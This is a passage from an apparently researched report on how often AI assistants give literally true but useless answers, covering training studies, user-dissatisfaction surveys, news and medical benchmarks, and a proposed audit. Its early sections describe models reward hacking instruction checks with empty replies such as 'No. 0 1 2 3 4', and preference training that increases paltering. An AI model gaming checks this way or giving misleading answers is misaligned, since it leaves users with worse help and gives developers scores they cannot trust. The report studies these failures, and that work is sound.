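Later work found the same trade-off in other models. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained three small models in five different setups and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of their replies from 1 to 10. "Reward hacking" in the title means earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. The table gives the averages on IFBench:

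| Training | Replies that satisfied the instructions | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.0% | 4.5 |
| Checkable instructions | 44.9% | 3.0 |
| Checkable instructions with the researchers' correction | 34.6% | 4.6 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judge rated each reply only as an answer to the original request, and a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice will be a worse recipe. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on requests where the model had satisfied the instructions both before and after training. The difficulty of complying can't easily explain that drop, because the model had complied with better replies before training. The smallest model's replies also shrank to less than a third of their former length, which suggests it was leaving out much of the answer.

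Large models can do this too. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in its reply and wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". Three language models rated this reply 2 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for its reply to the same request without the added instruction. The five-number reply passes IFBench's check, and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranks models on following instructions using only that kind of score. Someone choosing a model from such a ranking could easily pick one that gives emptier answers.

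Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that satisfied more instructions tended to give worse answers. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training on checkable instructions, because the models differ in many other ways. The experiments on small models are better evidence of cause because the researchers compared each model with itself.

Their correction uses the original model to estimate how likely a reply would be if the user had made the request without the added instructions. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is a very unlikely reply to a request for an explanation. The researchers first collect two replies from the original model, one to the request with the added instructions and one to the request alone, and work out how likely each is. They then adjust the reward:

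- A new reply that is less likely than the first gets the usual reward.
- One that falls between the two gets a small bonus, as long as it satisfies at least one instruction.
- One that is more likely than the second gets nothing.

The upper limit exists because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood without a limit, the smallest model's replies became more than three times as long and very repetitive, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. With both limits, the models kept their original quality but made less than half the gain in satisfying instructions. However, likelihood is only a rough guide to usefulness. If the original model tended to answer "none" when a course hadn't run, this method would help preserve that habit.

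### Rewarding answers that look useful

Preference training, by contrast, pushes models away from literal answers. Raters compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the reward model should score highly. A rater who sees "yes, I can" next to "it's six" will choose the second, so this training discourages the most obvious kind of literal answer. This also explains why adding a reward model made Tülu less likely to ignore the request.

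Raters usually judge an answer before anyone acts on it, so they reward answers that look useful. Suppose a shopper asks whether a jacket will keep them dry in heavy rain. One assistant replies that the jacket has a water-repellent coating and that hikers love it. Another says that it will keep out a light shower but soak through in heavy rain. Both replies are true. A rater who knows little about jackets may prefer the first because it sounds better, but a shopper who relies on it will get wet.

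The first reply is true but misleading, which is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses "bullshit" to mean statements made with indifference to the truth. It concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, makes assistants more prone to bullshit and notably increases paltering.

Checking each sentence for truth won't catch this problem. A training team that notices its model is too literal may add more preference training, and the model may then replace some useless answers with misleading ones. That can leave people worse off. The shopper, for example, might have checked the label if the assistant had said only that it sold the jacket in blue.

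Instructions can have a similar effect without any further training. *Machine Bullshit* also found that some prompts encourage particular forms of bullshit, including prompts for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that place the model between parties with different interests. The railway assistant with a sales target would be in the second situation.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

An obvious remedy is to wait until the shopper has worn the jacket in the rain before asking for a rating. This would be slow, and many people would never come back to give one. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a quicker version called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

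1. The model answers a question.
2. A simulation works out what might happen if the person acts on the answer.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the answer.
4. The developer trains the model on these later ratings.

The researchers tested the method in experiments with people and on three tasks in which an AI acts as a consultant. People did significantly better as a result of the advice when the AI was trained on hindsight ratings rather than immediate ones, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers also found some evidence that the benefits carried over to tasks outside the training.

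Judging an answer in hindsight comes closer than immediate approval to van Rooy's measure of an answer's worth, which depends on what the asker does next. Like Armstrong's exam for listeners, it is a way to judge an answer by its effect on the person who receives it. It requires a believable account of what that person would do and what would follow, whereas Armstrong's exam requires a good set of questions.

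A rater who looks only at the outcome will mark down good advice that turns out badly. For example, an assistant may reasonably tell someone they have plenty of time to catch a train, and the railway may then cancel it. Averaging over many simulated outcomes should reduce this problem, provided the simulation doesn't make unlikely events too common.

Omissions may be harder to catch than misleading statements. The wet shopper knows something was wrong with the advice. But a customer who hears that the café has no iced tea, and leaves without learning about the iced coffee, has no reason to give the barista a low rating. To catch the omission, an evaluator would have to see what the customer could have ordered as well as what happened.

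The simulation is also harder to trust when an answer has long-term effects. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects in complex, multi-stage situations, and suggests simulations that adapt as events unfold. A purchase is fairly easy to simulate, but it would be much harder to simulate a patient's year after an answer that left a false belief about their illness uncorrected.

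### Two published standards

Both companies also publish general standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution (2026) asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In the café example, answering "do you have iced tea?" with a bare "no" would be too literal, and pouring an iced coffee and charging the customer for it would be too liberal. Mentioning the iced coffee would avoid both mistakes.

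The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions when the rest of the conversation clearly points to something else.

The two standards would lead to the same answer for most of the questions discussed so far. Both call for giving the time when asked "can you tell me the time?" and for answering "drive" to the car wash question.

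The two standards differ more in emphasis when the wording is clear but the purpose is a guess. Suppose a developer asks for high-severity bugs only, and the model finds eight serious bugs and eight smaller ones. If the instruction is the clearest signal of what the developer wants, the model has a good reason to leave out the smaller ones. The constitution's standard gives more weight to the possibility that not mentioning them at all would be too literal. The model could satisfy both standards by listing the eight serious bugs and adding that it found eight smaller ones. The developer can read that in a second and ask for the rest. Fixing all 16 without permission would be hard to justify under either standard.

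A company's published standard describes its aims, and its models may fall short of them. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 doesn't infer requests that people didn't make. This is in some tension with the constitution, because some requests are indirect, and a model that never inferred them would sometimes read people too literally.

The companies' advice to developers is more specific than either standard, and their rules are similar. In one suggested prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells the model to read ambiguity "the way a careful colleague would", settling routine points itself and asking only when different readings would lead to materially different work. OpenAI suggests that GPT-6.2 stop to ask when it needs a decision from the user, when the scope of the task changes significantly, or before it does something irreversible.

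Some of these prompts also encourage a literal reading of questions. Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 that when a user asks a question or describes a problem, it should report what it finds and stop. If someone asks why a web page is slow, the model should explain the cause and not change the code until they ask for a fix.

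## How often deployed systems give such answers

The companies give no figures for how often their models read people too literally, and no one else appears to have published how often a deployed system gives literally true but useless answers. The nearest measurements come from studies of unhappy users, news, medicine and personal advice, and each study counts something slightly different.

### Why the rate is hard to measure

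Most tests only compare each answer with an answer key, so they count as correct answers that are literally true but useless, such as "none" in reply to a question about a course that never ran. Tests built to expose these answers often use questions chosen because a model had already failed them, as Cancer-Myth does, so their scores don't measure how often such answers occur in everyday use.

Logs of real conversations contain everyday questions, but they rarely record why anyone asked. "Where was she born?" looks the same whether the user needs to write to an archive or is settling a bet. Users' reactions don't supply the missing information. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) often rephrased a request, started again or tried another chatbot without explaining what was wrong. One said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Someone who wrongly concludes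 from an answer that everybody passed a course has no reason to complain, because they don't know they were misled.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well a user's next message can be used to detect a disappointing answer. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that disappointed them. Of the 824 messages they examined, 17.8% came directly after a disappointing answer, so random guessing would give an average precision of 17.8%. The best method reached about 33%, which is better than chance but far too unreliable for counting failures.

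Shared screenshots are a worse guide than logs to how often deployed systems give such answers. A screenshot can show that a system once gave an answer, but not how many people asked the question in earnest or got a sensible reply. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, discusses famous AI answers such as the advice to eat at least one small rock a day. People who repeat the question behind that answer already know how many rocks to eat and want a funny reply to talk about. Sarkar therefore advises researchers not to use such answers to argue for improvements to AI systems.

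Sarkar's examples are mostly false answers, but the same selection affects literal ones, including the replies about walking to the car wash. Screenshots probably make obviously literal answers look more common than they are, and less obvious ones look rarer. A bare "yes" to "can you tell me the time?" is funny at a glance, while "none" looks like an ordinary answer unless the reader knows that the course never ran.

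### What unhappy users complain about

For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to submit some of their ChatGPT conversations from the last 30 days that contained a disappointing answer. After filtering, they had 377 disappointing GPT-3.5 answers from 94 users. For each one, the user chose one or more of seven complaints.

The most common complaint, which applied to 168 of the 377 answers (45%), was that the answer didn't reflect the user's intent, instructions or context. (The researchers report 32% because they divide by the number of complaints.) Another 107 complaints were about answers that were too general, unoriginal or short of information. Either category could include literally true but useless answers, but both could also include many other answers, such as those that ignore an instruction and so don't satisfy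 even the wording of the request.

The researchers asked only for conversations with something wrong in them and paid extra for each additional bad answer, so neither number is a share of everything ChatGPT said to these users. The study gives better evidence on whether users could fix the problems. Of those they tried to fix, 72% remained unresolved, so with GPT-3.5, one extra question was often not enough to get a useful answer.

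The share was lower for voice systems. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with audio models into 25 categories, and 82 of the cases (13.2%) involved misunderstood intent. This doesn't show that the newer systems understood people better, because Kim and colleagues offered only seven categories, and people can also dislike a voice for sounding monotonous or unnatural.

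A much larger study, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), includes conversations that nobody complained about. It used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

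The label closest to a useless literal answer is the "silent mismatch", in which the AI addresses a goal the user didn't have, but plausibly enough that neither side mentions it. This was one of the three most common labels, each of which was more common than openly visible failure, found in 7,632 conversations. It must therefore apply to more than 7.6% of all the conversations.

The definition is an awkward fit for literal answers, though. It describes an AI that answers a question the user didn't ask, so the label includes plain misreadings and may exclude some answers that respond to exactly what the user asked. It is also hard to apply. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed about the label 89% of the time when they worked from the same summary of each conversation, but 75% of the time when they read the conversations themselves.

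ChatGPT has also changed a lot since 2024. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Failures of all kinds fell from 41.7% to under 10%. If the labels are right, silent mismatches must also be below 10%, at least on the first reply. But Opus 4.6 was now labelling its own answers and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed more failures than before.

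### News answers that lack context

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists judge whether answers left out something a reader needed. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

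They found that 14% of answers had a significant problem with context, meaning that the answer didn't give a non-expert enough information or relevant perspectives to understand it. Significant problems with sourcing (31%) and accuracy (20%) were more common, and 45% of answers had at least one significant problem.

Missing context is relevant here because an answer can lack context even when every sentence in it is true. But such an answer can also contain errors. A Gemini answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute presented a satirical radio sketch as fact, and one journalist wrote that it had "zero context, nothing". The published totals don't show how many answers had both problems. Since more answers had accuracy problems than context problems, the share that lacked context but was otherwise accurate could be anywhere from 0% to 14%.

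The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the study, lists three kinds of context problem: leaving out an important detail, leaving out an important viewpoint, and going off topic. The first two fit the subject of this report well, but the third doesn't, because an off-topic answer fails to answer even the literal question.

The journalists also rated answers for an imagined non-expert with no specified purpose. Someone who asks "is Türkiye in the EU?" to answer a quiz question needs only "no", but a journalist might want a line about its application to join.

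A different mix of questions could also easily have produced a much higher or lower rate. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The broadcasters chose questions that audiences had asked, but gave each one equal weight.

### Medical advice with something missing

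In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested medical advice from 20 main language models and four AI tools made for clinicians, and found that most of the serious errors were omissions. They built 100 cases and 1,000 variants from questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, changing the details to protect patients. The revised version covers models up to June 2026.

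Three doctors rated a long list of possible actions for each case. For a simple urinary infection, for example, a good reply might recommend a urine test and a standard antibiotic, and tell the patient when to come back. Leaving out a recommended action counted as an error of omission, and recommending a harmful one as an error of commission. The researchers called an error severe only if all three doctors gave it the most serious rating.

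Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. That 80% is a share of errors across all the systems, and one answer can contain several errors, so multiplying the two figures doesn't give the rate at which the worst system gave useless answers.

An incomplete plan can still be useful. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following the advice of any tested system. However, a single missing test could be exactly what a particular doctor needed to know about.

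The count probably overstates the omissions too. The AI model that marked the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect in a specialist's reply. Doctors left things out as well. In a trial with 101 doctors, those who had help from GPT-5.4 often dropped its appropriate suggestions.

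### Sympathy in place of advice

The measurement closest to this subject is a benchmark in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026). The paper studies "goal displacement", in which a model offers warmth or reassurance instead of the help a user asked for. In its example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply suggests taking time to process the news and reaching out to friends. This advice is harmless and answers the question, but it doesn't mention filing for unemployment benefits or checking health insurance.

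Raters identify such replies by ignoring every purely supportive sentence and judging what is left. If almost nothing useful remains, the reply gets the worst score. A warm reply that also contains practical steps passes.

Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. The main test uses 130 scenarios in which some fact, such as a missed deadline, rules out the obvious answer. In half of those, the user is also distressed. Displacement rates ranged from 0% for five models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

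The seven models that Ariel and Laban class as frontier models displaced the goal in 2.6% of their replies overall. Nearly all of those replies came from one older model, GPT-4o, which displaced the goal 17% of the time. The other six did so in 2 of 780 replies, or about 0.3%. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

These rates should be higher than those in everyday use, because the researchers checked that each scenario was likely to make at least one leading model fail. In 65 control scenarios with neither distress nor an awkward fact, only 0.7% of replies across all 18 models displaced the goal.

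The benchmark gives only a rough count of literally true but useless answers. It doesn't check whether replies are true, and a reply that encourages an impossible plan may well be false. It also covers only one kind of useless answer, empty sympathy. A model could avoid that completely and still answer "none" to a question about a course that never ran.

Another 35 scenarios test for the reverse mistake, in which the user wants only sympathy and the model starts solving the problem. The frontier models did this in 8.2% of replies, and Mistral 7B in 41.9%. Training a model to find a practical purpose behind every message could make this mistake more common.

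### How close each measurement comes

| Setting | What was counted | Rate | Closeness to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 users reviewing their own chats | Disappointing answers that missed the user's intent, instructions or context | 45% of 377 disappointing answers | Distant: leaves out satisfactory answers and includes ignored instructions |
| Users of audio models | Complaints about misunderstood intent | 13.2% of 621 complaints | Distant, for similar reasons |
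| ChatGPT logs, 2023–24 | Conversations with a "silent mismatch" | More than 7.6% of 100,000 | Partial: covers missed goals, but includes misread questions |
| Old ChatGPT requests, newer models | Failures of any kind | Under 10% of replies to 2,000 requests | Distant: at best an upper limit |
| News questions, four assistants | Answers with a significant lack of context | 14% of 2,709 | Partial: some were also inaccurate, and nobody recorded a purpose |
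| Medical cases, 24 systems | Severe errors that were omissions | Over 80% of severe errors | Partial: the rest of the advice may have been useful |
| Advice scenarios, seven frontier models | Replies with sympathy in place of help | 2.6% of replies to 130 scenarios per model | Close: but chosen to provoke the failure, with truth unchecked |

These rates can't be meaningfully averaged because they are shares of different things. The first two are shares of complaints and the medical figure is a share of errors, so none of the three measures the percentage of all answers that are useless. The advice benchmark is the best evidence about recent models, but it covers only one type of failure.

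### Counting useless answers directly

A researcher could measure the rate with two separate judgements on each answer: whether it is true and fits the wording, and whether it serves the purpose. An audit along these lines would work as follows:

1. Recruit ordinary users and take a random sample of their questions, not just the ones that went badly.
2. Have each user write down what they wanted to decide, do or understand, before they see the answer if possible.
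3. Give the question and answer to one group of raters, without the stated purpose. They judge whether the answer is true and fits the wording.
4. Give a second group the purpose as well. They judge whether the answer left the user better placed to achieve it.
5. Count the answers that pass the first judgement and fail the second.

Kim and colleagues have shown that part of this is practical, since their participants shared real conversations and explained what they were for. The main changes would be to sample at random and to ask about the purpose sooner, because a user who explains it afterwards may unconsciously adjust it to fit the answer.

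The raters should set aside refusals, which would probably be rare. The broadcasters received only 17 refusals to 3,113 questions, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in one set of chatbot logs and under 1% in another.

Suppose an audit of 1,000 answers produces these invented results:

| | Serves the purpose | Doesn't serve the purpose |
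|---|---|---|
| True and fits the wording | 880 | 30 |
| False or doesn't fit the wording | 20 | 70 |

An ordinary accuracy test would give this system 91% and count the 30 useless answers as successes. A survey of whether users got what they needed would find 100 failures, without separating those 30 from the 70 that were wrong or off the point. The 20 answers in the bottom left might include "it's 3:10" said at 3:08, which a strict rater could mark false even though it was good enough for the asker.

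The researcher should then ask the system the 30 questions again, this time stating the purpose of each. If the new answer is useful, the system had a better answer available and failed to give it. If not, the system may have had no more information to give.

Thirty in 1,000 is 3%, but another random sample would give a slightly different count. A common formula for a 95% confidence interval is:

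rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of answers)

This gives about 1.9% to 4.1%. The Wilson interval, which works better for rare events, gives 2.1% to 4.3%. Either way, the audit could rule out a rate of 10% but couldn't distinguish 2.5% from 3.5%.

Disagreement between raters adds more uncertainty. If two raters each flag 30 of 1,000 answers as useless, but only 18 are the same ones, they agree about 976 answers. Nearly all of that agreement is about answers that neither of them flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

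The count is 18 if both raters must flag an answer and 42 if one is enough. Including sampling error as well widens the plausible range to between 1.1% and 5.6%. A third rater could settle the 24 disputed answers. If that rater flagged 12 of them, the count would be 30 again, but it would still depend on how strictly that rater judged.

Ariel and Laban's results suggest that people can make the second judgement fairly consistently. Two raters who hadn't helped design the benchmark reached a kappa of 0.79 when scoring displacement, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The averaged scores of two AI judges reached only 0.49 against those raters. AI judges could help find doubtful cases, but people should decide the final count.

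Agreement isn't enough if both raters make the same mistake. Because useless answers are rare, even a small tendency to flag good answers can distort the result. Suppose the raters miss 20% of the truly useless answers. Then:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of all other answers that the raters wrongly flag. With 30 answers flagged out of 1,000, the true rate would be:

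| False-alarm rate | True rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0% |

If the raters wrongly flag 3% of useful answers, all 30 flags could be mistakes. The researcher could estimate this rate by mixing in answers that the original askers had confirmed were useful and counting how many the raters flag.

A sample of 1,000 may also be too small to measure how often the best systems give useless answers. If the raters found none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. At that volume, even a failure rate of one in a thousand would mean 2.6 million failures a day.

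The researcher could learn more from the same effort by sampling extra questions of the kinds most likely to go wrong, then weighting the results by how common those kinds are. Requests phrased as questions, such as "can you translate this song?", made up about 5% of the requests and questions in Šekrst and Karlić's 2025 sample. If an audit checked 1,000 of these and found 20 useless answers, the rate for this kind of request would be 2%, which would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. A general sample of 1,000 questions would probably contain only about one such useless answer.
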